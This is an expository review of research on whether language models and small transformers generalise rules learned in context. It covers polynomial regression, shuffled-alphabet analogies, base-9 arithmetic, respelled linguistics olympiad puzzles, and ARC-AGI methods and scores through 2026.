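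How quickly the error grows as coefficients get larger depends on the training distribution. The transformer of Garg and colleagues had a scaled error of 0.028 when its coefficients tripled, compared with 0.15 here. They drew the training coefficients from a bell curve, which has no cutoff, so their network sometimes trained on coefficients two or three times the typical size. Naim and colleagues' network was never trained on one above 1. The two setups also differ in other ways, including the number of coefficients, so the training distribution can only be part of the explanation.

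### New kinds of function

Polynomials with larger coefficients are still the kind of function the network trained on. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) had earlier studied what happens when the kind of function changes, in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on mixtures of function families. One mixture combined linear functions of all 20 inputs with linear functions of only 2 of them. The network learned to choose between the two families from a few examples, and then predicted about as well on each as a network trained on that family alone.

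A network trained on straight lines and on waves fitted either one well, but when the examples came from a line and a wave added together, its predictions were reasonable only if one of the two clearly dominated. Otherwise they were erratic. Predictions for waves with rare frequencies broke down only when the frequencies were so rare that about 100 of the billion training functions went beyond them.

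*Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with another small transformer. Given examples of an unfamiliar function, the model seemed to fit them with a function of a kind it was pretrained on.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried to make their setup more like a language model by sorting numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token. Training made no progress, so their results concern networks that read and write numbers directly. They acknowledge that in ordinary language it is much less clear what a family of tasks is, or what it would mean to add two tasks.

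### What carries over to language models

The bounded-output theorem applies to a network that computes its answer as one number from one vector. It does not limit the numbers a language model can write, because a language model uses its final vector to score the possible next tokens and writes a large number as a series of digits. Bounded scores can still select any digit at each step. The theorem is more relevant to small transformers that predict numbers directly from examples. Researchers already use these transformers on tables of data and in scientific estimation, and Naim and colleagues aim their warning mainly at such systems.

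Attention can become too concentrated in any transformer, but experiments on language models are needed to show whether this impairs their ability to learn a new rule. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude from such experiments that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of running an independent symbolic algorithm.

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports a much larger set of tests, covering four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks include deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 0s, whether one string is another reversed, and whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Prompts contained up to 100 demonstrations. Small random generators produced the inputs, and de Wynter changed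 the generators' probabilities to create four more test sets, each further from the demonstrations than the last. The rule stayed the same, so this is an input shift, whereas larger polynomial coefficients are a task shift. Because 5% of the labels had random errors, a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95%.

The models learned something from the demonstrations. Average accuracy usually peaked with 50 to 100 of them, far more than the handful people associate with few-shot prompting. Replacing the instructions with random words greatly reduced accuracy when there were few demonstrations, but with enough of them the models did nearly as well as with the real instructions. Results varied widely between tasks of similar formal difficulty. Average accuracy peaked at 94% for spotting a fixed pattern in a string but at 63% for checking a path through a maze. Simpler machine-learning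 methods beat the models' average on several tasks, although those methods trained on 2,000 examples while the models saw at most 100.

GPT-4o's average accuracy matched or exceeded the usual level when every demonstration had the negative label. This makes it less certain what the models learned, because demonstrations with only one label cannot show where the boundary between the two labels lies. They may have helped mainly by showing what the inputs looked like and how to answer.

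On average, accuracy fell only slightly as the test inputs moved away from the demonstrations, unlike the collapse on polynomials. The fitted slope averaged −0.6, compared with +5.2 for adding demonstrations. It was steepest, at −1.4, for prompts that told the model to write out a given series of steps, though it varied widely between cases. Some of this decline may reflect badly formatted answers, which counted as wrong. When de Wynter separated those from wrong labels, the step-by-step prompts were no longer clearly more sensitive than the others.

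De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. De Wynter's standard resembles Naim and colleagues' second definition, since it requires low error whatever distribution the test inputs come from. The usual definition in learning theory is more lenient, because it requires low error only when training and test examples come from the same distribution.

### Written working and code

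The polynomial networks had to produce each answer in a single pass, whereas a language model can write out its working and use each line as input for the next. If a prompt gives 0 → 24 and 1 → 6 and asks for the output for 5, the model can write that the constant is 24 and the slope is 6 − 24 = −18, so the answer is 24 − 90 = −66. No step requires it to have trained on lines with coefficients of that size. If it can run code, it can pass the examples to a least-squares routine, which works equally well for coefficients of 1 or 1,000. The transformer with built-in ridge regression is a small-scale version of this arrangement, and was the only design that still worked when the scale changed.

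Naim and colleagues and Yadlowsky and colleagues tested models that could not write out working or run code, so their polynomial results do not establish a limit on current language models. De Wynter's tests with step-by-step prompts come closest to testing written working, but the prompts imposed a fixed procedure on models with no special training in long reasoning. De Wynter left out reasoning models and expects them to do better, but to remain sensitive to shifts and inconsistent across tasks. Longer working may not fix the problem, since in Javanmard and colleagues' analysis of linear regression, some shifts made each further revision worse.

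De Wynter cites proofs that a transformer with unlimited working space could in principle carry out any computation, but these do not show that a trained model will find the right one. A least-squares routine helps only after the model has selected a line or a polynomial as the form of the rule. Naim and colleagues made that choice for their hybrid network by building in ridge regression, and they note that in many real applications nobody knows in advance which fitting method is appropriate.

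## Letter and language puzzles rewritten in unfamiliar symbols

Researchers rewrite word puzzles in new symbols but keep the logic, much as raising a polynomial's coefficients changes the numbers in a rule but not its form. What a model remembers about the old symbols then no longer helps, and can lead it to a wrong answer.

### One analogy in two alphabets

Letter-string analogies come from Douglas Hofstadter, who used them to study how people make analogies. Each puzzle shows one string turning into another, and the solver must change a new string in the same way. The table shows one puzzle in the ordinary alphabet and again in a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q. The prompt includes the full shuffled alphabet.

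| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| New string | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

The rule in both columns is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In the shuffled alphabet, q follows r. A model that falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer t n j s.

Researchers call these puzzles zero-shot, although each one contains a demonstration of its rule. The demonstration fits more than one rule. For example, "replace the last letter with e" also fits the first example, and gives i j k e. Testers count the more abstract answer as correct, and most people give that answer on simple puzzles.

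### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Webb, Holyoak and Lu began the dispute with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which compared GPT-3 with 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better overall on the letter-string puzzles, and the researchers concluded that it had learned to reason by analogy.

Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023), using a shuffled alphabet and rules that moved two letters along instead of one. GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply except at removing a repeated letter (a b b c d → a b c d), which doesn't require knowing the order of the alphabet. People's accuracy stayed high. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell also found that models did worse with shuffled alphabets.

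Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the critics had tested the wrong ability, because solving a shuffled puzzle requires a model to convert letters into positions in a list, and language models are known to count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 with and without a tool for running code. It did about as well as the 196 people they recruited when it had the tool, and worse when it didn't. GPT-4 used the code only to look up positions, and nobody had told it to. In 46% of its errors, its answer followed some other valid rule, compared with 39% of errors by the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

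The two conditions also differed in whether GPT-4 could write out its reasoning before answering. It could with the code tool, and usually did, but without the tool it was instructed to give only the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have shown how much.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed with a larger study. They made 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, made others from non-letter symbols, and recruited 263 people online. Some puzzles also changed the form of the new string, for example from letters to numbers, so the solver had to apply the change in a b c d → a b c e to 1 2 3 4. The table gives average accuracy over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one. The puzzles with two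 or three changes of form did not use the symbols.

| Changes of form | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every kind of alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger and did especially badly with symbols. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet, so their scores had little room to fall.

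Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models which letter came next, or before, in each alphabet, and the answers were usually right. This weakens the counting explanation, because to find the next letter a model only has to locate a letter in the printed list and copy what follows it, much as an induction head does. Counting better explains the results for rules that move two letters along, which GPT-4 did do worse on. Lewis and Mitchell did not test written working, code or reasoning models, so their study does not contradict the finding that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles with a tool.

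Their other experiments suggest that unfamiliar symbols alone are not a problem. They gave models three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. GPT-4 completed 81% of the original grids and 79% of those with symbols in place of digits. An unfamiliar layout, however, can do as much harm as an unfamiliar alphabet. When the missing cell was no longer always at the bottom right, GPT-4 completed only 48% of the grids, while people's score rose from 72% to 77%. The symbol grids left out rules that count upwards, because the symbols have no order. Together with Hodel and West's exception for repeated letters, this suggests that new symbols do most harm when the rule relies on an order that the model has memorised.

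The published version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), limits the claim in its title to GPT models, the family Lewis and Mitchell had tested. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, reports that both children and adults easily transferred analogies to unfamiliar domains, while the language models did not. The GPT scores here are for models from 2022 to early 2024, so they are poor evidence about current models.

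### Addition in base 9

Lewis and Mitchell took the idea of checking whether a model understands the altered alphabet from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), who altered 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess. Their paper, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treats a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions people normally take for granted, such as the use of base 10 in arithmetic. A model that has learned the general procedure should perform nearly as well when w changes and f stays the same.

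Base-9 addition works like the base-8 sums that Gemma-2 attempted, except that a column carries when it reaches nine. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) gives the example 75 + 48. In the right-hand column, 5 and 8 make thirteen, which is one nine and four, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. In the next column, 7, 4 and the carried 1 make twelve, which is one nine and three, so the answer is 134. Ordinary addition gives 123.

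Wu and colleagues tested the early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. On two-digit sums, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect in base 10 to nearly zero in another base. To check that a model had understood the instruction, they asked it for the next number after a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). GPT-4 usually passed such checks, so a misread prompt is unlikely to explain its errors on the altered tasks.

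All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in the rarer bases 9 and 11, so familiarity with a base apparently mattered more than its closeness to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked sums narrowed the gap with base 10, but it remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the last few examples added little. The researchers also asked for code that draws an object. 99% of GPT-3.5's programs were valid for ordinary drawings, compared with 62% for upside-down objects, 71% for objects rotated by 90 degrees and 75% for objects rotated by 180 degrees.

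Some ability also transferred. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did well on the usual version of a task tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model. They did not test people, and they concede that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10 for any solver, because its sums have more digits.

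### Olympiad problems with a new spelling

Linguistics olympiads give school students a few phrases in an unfamiliar language, with English translations, and ask them to work out the grammar and translate new phrases. An earlier benchmark, LINGOLY, used 90 such puzzles from the United Kingdom's competition. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that models beat people on several types of puzzle, but that LINGOLY's creators thought multi-step reasoning was still difficult for models that could not rely on memory.

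In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) respelled 82 of the competition's problems to remove that help. They swapped letters throughout each problem to produce up to six versions of it, and replaced the language's name with "Language X". The text adventures in a later section use invented names for a similar purpose.

Exchanging letters at random could make a problem unsolvable. The Turkish ending that means "without" shows why. Its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it:

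| Ending | Last vowel of the word |
|---|---|
| -suz | o, u |
| -siz | e, i |
| -sız | a, ı |
| -süz | ö, ü |

The vowels in each pair resemble each other in how the mouth forms them, and solvers can use this to spot the rule. A valid respelling therefore moves whole pairs. Suppose it exchanges e with o and i with u. Then *evsiz* ("homeless") becomes *ovsuz*, and *tuzsuz* ("without salt") becomes *tizsiz*. The words no longer look like their Turkish originals, but the table above still describes them. (A real version would change consonants as well.)

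The team wrote separate rules for each problem. They did not change personal names or borrowed words that solvers might need, such as *bòkòsè* for "box" in a problem about the language Taa. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved every problem.

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, and no model scored above 48% on the respelled ones. An answer had to match the key exactly. The table shows how reasoning affected some models' scores on the respelled problems.

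| Model | Version | Respelled problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | February 2025 | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | February 2025 | 30% |
| o3-mini, high effort | January 2025 | 31% |
| o3-mini, low effort | January 2025 | 13% |

Longer reasoning clearly helped, but GPT-5 still got only about 31% on the hardest level, compared with 81% on the easiest. Its overall score fell to 29% when only the worst version of each question was counted. Occasional slips can lower this score sharply. A solver with an independent 90% chance of answering each of six versions correctly would get all six right only 53% of the time.

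GPT-5 still ranks first in the March 2026 version of the paper. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models would probably score above 48%.

### Why scores fall

A lower score after respelling could have several causes, and each calls for a different control.

| Possible cause | Control | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model had memorised the answers | Use unpublished problems | No drop after respelling |
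| The new spelling breaks into awkward tokens | Split both versions into single characters | No drop after respelling |
| The model cannot infer the rule | State the rule or the steps that reveal it | Higher scores on respelled problems |

Failure to infer the rule cannot cause a drop on its own, because the rule is the same in both versions. A model that cannot infer it will fail both times unless it has another way to the answer to the original. As a simplification, let r be the share of questions that a model can work out, and k the share of the remaining questions that it can answer from memory. Then

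original score = r + (1 − r) × k

respelled score = r

The best scores of 59% and 48% give a k of about 0.21, so memory would supply the answers to about a fifth of the questions the model could not work out. This assumes that strange spelling does not make the reasoning harder.

Memorised answers are not the main source of k. Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online. Respelling these problems still lowered the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning, from 25% to 20%, and that of GPT-4o from 16% to 9%. Five problems is a small sample, but all four models they tested did worse. As with the hidden grid puzzles, the models' training data could still have included similar problems.

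Knowledge of the language itself seems more important. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve each problem, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Respelling lowered average scores most for widely documented languages, by 57 to 59 percentage points for Japanese, Finnish and Italian.

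The evidence on tokenisation is weaker. Khouja and colleagues tested one model, Aya 23, with three ways of splitting the words:

| Tokens | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Single characters | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Splitting the words into single characters did not raise the score on respelled problems, so awkward tokens are unlikely to explain the whole drop from the original problems. But the scores are close to zero, and single characters may also be awkward for the model. When dashes separated the characters, the drop shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6, mainly because the original problems became harder. The model may use a familiar word's usual tokens to retrieve information about the word. If so, splitting the word removes access to that information as well as the convenient tokens, and this control cannot separate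 the two effects.

Unfamiliar spelling may also make a problem harder for any solver. To measure this, the team gave 172 people who spoke only English one of six easy problems each, half of them in the original spelling and the rest in the new one. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. These people did not know the languages, so lost knowledge could not explain their lower scores. On the same problems, the average drop across models was 8.6 points according to the paper's main text and 12.8 according to its appendix, but reasoning models lost only about as much as people did. Unfamiliarity could therefore account for the reasoning models' entire drop on these problems. The team had mostly chosen languages that Google Translate did not cover, so the models had less knowledge of them to draw on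 than they would of Japanese or Italian.

### Inferring a rule and following one

If models score low on respelled problems because they cannot infer the rules, explaining the solutions should raise their scores. Khouja and colleagues tested this by giving four models the respelled versions of two problems, along with solution steps written for the original spelling. The average score rose from 66% to 76%. Some of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the steps, but about a quarter of the answers were still wrong even with the steps provided. The two problems were chosen because their solutions are short, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty on the hardest problems comes from finding the steps rather than applying them.

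In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages in plain English and gave no example outputs, so models did not have to infer the rules. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", and the strong form of this criticism implies that models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words or letters usually occur together. The researchers chose rules that go against those patterns.

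One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt asked for an ordinary story. The second listed the rare pairs and asked for a story in ordinary English. The third gave the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. For each prompt, the table shows the median share of a story's letter pairs that were on the list, across 50 stories.

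| Model | No list | List shown, story in English | List to be used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Including the pairs in the prompt had only a small effect by itself, so echoing the prompt does not explain the results in the last column. A base version of Llama, with no instruction tuning, used almost none of the pairs even when instructed to. Because the measure counts letters, a meaningless story could score well. Translation was a stricter test because it had an answer key. Some models matched the key exactly, even for a rule whose correct answers contained no characters from the prompt.

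This is good evidence that models can follow a new rule that runs against familiar patterns, but not that they can learn one from examples. A model that has been told the rule does not have to choose between candidate rules, so it does not matter whether examples would single one out. Letter-string puzzles with a shuffled alphabet are an intermediate case, because the prompt states the alphabet but the model must infer the rule. *KOR-Bench* also states its new rules in words. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73% on it and GPT-4o 58%, so models can still misapply a rule stated in plain words.

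Those mistakes can be serious. In base 9, accuracy sometimes fell close to zero even though Wu and colleagues told their models which base to use. In Ye and colleagues' base-8 sums, Gemma-2 had to infer the base from examples, so its errors could come from failing to find the rule or from misapplying it. A tester could find out which by giving it the same sums with the base stated.

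## Grid puzzles solved from a few examples (ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2)

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, without any words. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet published the first collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a harder collection, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in May 2025, and the company's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8% in November 2026. Researchers disagree about what such scores show about learning new rules.

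### A puzzle worked through

People see the grids as coloured squares, while language models usually get rows of digits, one digit per colour. In the made-up puzzle below, 0 is the black background.

| Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 3 0 0 | 3 3 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 8 8 8 0 |
| 3 3 0 0 | 3 3 0 0 | 0 0 6 0 | 0 0 6 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
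| 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 6 0 | 0 6 6 0 | 0 0 0 4 |

In the first example, a green square of four cells stays and a single blue cell disappears. In the second, three magenta cells stay and a single red one disappears. Most people would read this as "keep the larger shape and erase the other". The answer is then a grid with three light-blue cells in the top row and nothing else. To find it, the solver has to treat touching cells of one colour as an object, compare the sizes of the objects and copy the larger one to the same place.

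Real puzzles are usually much harder. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, the median puzzle has three examples, and every puzzle follows a different rule. The solver gets two attempts at each output, and the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* require one of them to match the answer in every cell. A model that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently, would still make at least one error in about a third of its attempts at a 20-by-20 grid.

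### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. A chess program can play superbly and be unable to learn anything else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that its developers did not prepare it for. Leaving out the weights he attaches to different tasks and levels of skill, the measure is an average over tasks of

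generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the task-relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is what it has taken in since. Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what that experience supports. Chollet defines all three using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so a benchmark can only approximate the measure.

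ARC tries to keep the prior knowledge and experience that its puzzles draw on small and equal for everyone. The puzzles are supposed to need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, which children typically acquire before age four. Experience of each puzzle's rule is limited to the few examples.

However, the percentage of puzzles solved leaves out the denominator of Chollet's measure. A system trained on thousands of similar puzzles could solve the same percentage as one that had seen only the examples, although their scores on Chollet's measure would be very different. ARC Prize also publishes the cost per puzzle, which is useful but reflects computing at test time, not experience.

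The human baselines for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were measured differently. Two people attempted the original private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited members of the public, gave each puzzle to between two and ten of them, and kept only puzzles that at least two had solved. "Humans solve 100%" therefore describes how the foundation selected the puzzles, not any person's score. A puzzle that only 30% of people could solve would still have about an 85% chance of being kept if ten people tried it. The average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A model can beat that average and still fail on puzzles that many people find easy.

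### Five ways to raise the score

In plain in-context learning, the model is given the examples in a prompt and writes the new grid directly. For years this worked badly on ARC, even as language models did well on other benchmarks. The methods that raised scores each add something to this basic approach, and developers often combine them.

| Method | What it adds to plain in-context learning | Do the weights change for each puzzle? |
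|---|---|---|
| Program search | Explicit candidate rules, with an exact check against the examples | No |
| Specialised direct prediction | Earlier practice on grids, and a comparison of several views of the puzzle | No |
| Test-time training | A short training run on the puzzle's own examples | Yes |
| Long written reasoning | Space to propose and reject rules before answering | No |
| Refinement loop | Repeated attempts, each guided by feedback on the last | Not usually |

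In **program search**, a designer writes a set of basic operations, such as "find the objects", "sort by size" and "keep the last", and a computer tries combinations until one reproduces every example. Keeping the larger shape might take four operations. With 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four and a trillion sequences of six, so the search needs guidance.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a system that solves these puzzles without a neural network. It compresses the examples by looking for short programs that account for a lot of the grids, and uses pattern-matchers based on core knowledge to choose where to look. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of CPU time on each. That is low by current standards, but a person can read the program and see exactly which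 rule it applied, which is much harder with a neural network.

In **direct prediction**, a network writes the output grid itself, as a language model does in plain in-context learning, but developers first train the network on many ARC puzzles. In the 2024 competition, a team called the ARChitects did this with a language model with 8 billion weights. They added altered copies of puzzles to its training data, then had the model generate several likely answers and choose among them.

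Altered copies also help with that choice. Rotating every grid in a puzzle or swapping its colours usually leaves the logic intact, so a correct answer should look probable in every version. The team scored each answer by multiplying the probabilities the model gave it across the versions. Suppose answer A gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 in three versions, and answer B gets 0.3 in each. A is more probable in two of the three, but its product is 0.0036 and B's is 0.027, so B is chosen. Answers that depend on a particular layout or colouring tend to lose under this scheme.

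In **test-time training**, the examples also serve as training data. Given three examples, the system can make three practice puzzles by hiding the output of each in turn and using the other two as demonstrations. Rotations and reflections bring the total to 24, and swapping colours gives thousands more. The system takes a few steps of gradient descent on these puzzles before attempting the real question.

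Test-time training changes the model's weights, so it is not in-context learning. Dherin and colleagues showed mathematically that a prompt acts on a transformer as if it had changed the weights, but the actual weights stay the same. A competition score that relies on test-time training is therefore poor evidence of how well a fixed model learns from its prompt, even though both methods start from the same examples. The top competition entries of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles.

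Some developers drop pretraining on text altogether. In CompressARC, Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu start a network of only 76,000 weights from random values and train it on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes, looking for the shortest description of the grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. This is a striking result for the distinction between recognising a task and learning one, since a network with no earlier training has no tasks to recognise. (Its design does include assumptions about grids, for example that rotated and recoloured versions follow the same logic.)

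Larger networks of this type train on many puzzles together. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and repeatedly revises its answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treats each grid as a picture. Its standard image network, trained only on ARC data and then retrained at test time, scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1.

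**Long written reasoning.** Reasoning models can test candidate rules on the examples in writing before they answer. This still counts as in-context learning. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version, which reasons for longer, wrote 138,000. Both solved it, so the extra length was not always necessary.

**Refinement loops** put the cycle of proposing, checking and revising into software around the model. Jeremy Berman's system evolves rules written in English, while Eric Pang's evolves Python programs and builds up a library of useful parts. In the start-up Poetiq's system, a language model writes code for the puzzle, the software runs it on the examples, and the model repairs any errors. With Gemini 3 Pro, Poetiq's system raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

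The loop works because the examples come with correct outputs, which many real tasks lack. But it can't choose between two rules that both fit every example. Johan Land built a solver to address this problem. It generates candidates separately through text, images and code, then a judge model compares all the lines of reasoning in one prompt. Land reports that the judge can pick out a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached, which a majority vote would reject. The solver scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $39 a puzzle.

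### How the scores rose

The puzzles come in sets with different degrees of secrecy. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 1,000 public training puzzles and three test sets of 120 each: public, semi-private and private. The semi-private set is unpublished, but ARC Prize uses it to test commercial models, so its puzzles have passed through the companies' servers. Nobody outside ARC Prize has seen the private set, which decides the final ranking of the annual competition. Competition entries run without internet access, so they cannot call a commercial model, and winners must publish their code.

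ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. That December, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. Ten of the 2026 entries in ARC Prize's *Results* score exactly 98.5%. The last few puzzles may be ambiguous or faulty, since so many different models have the same score.

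Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were near zero again for a while. The December 2025 figures below come from ARC Prize (2025), the 2026 figures for commercial models come from ARC Prize's current results, and the latest competition score comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | Commercial model |
| November 2025 | NVARC | 24.03% | Offline competition, private set, $0.20 a puzzle |
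| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 37.6% | Commercial model, $2.20 a puzzle |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | Commercial model in a special harness, about $30 a puzzle |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | Commercial model |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | Commercial model |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's system | 91.25% | Offline competition, private set |

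The most informative comparison in the table is between the two competition scores, because both come from the private set and neither system could use a larger model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the computing budget for competition entries as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. In January 2026 Chollet and his colleagues thought that reaching the competition's 85% target was now mainly an engineering problem, but that doing it efficiently still needed new scientific ideas. Four teams passed 85% that year.

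Small models have also improved, but less evenly. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports only 7% on ARC-AGI-2 for a small transformer trained from scratch. By December 2026, a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. Reflection's Beam 1.0, a pretrained model, scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 therefore still vary among weaker systems, but they no longer vary much among the best ones.

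### Practice on the same kind of puzzle

Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of ARC's colour code, described in the first section, is the best-known sign that commercial models' training data includes these puzzles. Some of this exposure is deliberate and allowed, since the foundation publishes the training puzzles for developers to use. OpenAI, for example, trained the preview version of o3 on three quarters of the public training set for ARC-AGI-1.

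Chollet and his colleagues worry less about memorised answers than about practice on public puzzles that improves scores on similar hidden ones. Poetiq tried to measure the effect by comparing scores on the two kinds of puzzle. It found that many language models do significantly worse on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 than on the public set, as they would if they had memorised public answers. But the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Poetiq describes the ARC-AGI-2 sets as more tightly calibrated, so the gap on ARC-AGI-1 cannot be attributed to memorisation alone.

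There are two reasons not to make too much of familiarity with the puzzles. First, OpenAI had trained on ARC puzzles, but the version of o3 it released in 2025, which was not identical to the preview, still scored 3% on a new collection with the same format and core knowledge. Knowing what the puzzles look like was evidently not enough. Second, Chen's system can't have trained on the 120 puzzles in the private set, and for each of them it had to settle on a rule that fitted the examples.

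The model may well have met the parts of those rules before. Vakde notes that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, and considers this a strength of the benchmark. If so, ARC mostly tests whether a system can find the right combination of familiar operations from about three examples, much as off-by-one addition did with a single extra operation. This is a real ability, which Gemma-2 largely lacked when it had to combine two steps in base 8, but it falls short of Chollet's definition. A vast training set and plenty of practice on grids give a model a large denominator in Chollet's measure of efficiency, so a score of 95.8% is compatible with quite modest efficiency.

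A direct test would change the format of the puzzles and keep their logic, as the respelled language puzzles do. The tester could replace the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols or present the grids as lists of coordinates. If models' scores fell and people's did not, the drop would show how much the practised format contributes. A wholly new format changes too much at once to answer this. For example, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on the foundation's interactive games in July 2026, but the games also require exploration and planning.

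### Right answers from unintended rules

The rule "keep the colour with the higher number" also solves the made-up puzzle at the start of this section. In the first example, the surviving shape has the digit 3 and the erased cell has the digit 1. In the second, 6 survives and 2 is erased. In the test, 8 is higher than 4, so it gives the correct answer and gets the same score as the intended rule. A model reading digits might find this rule, but a person looking at colours would be very unlikely to.

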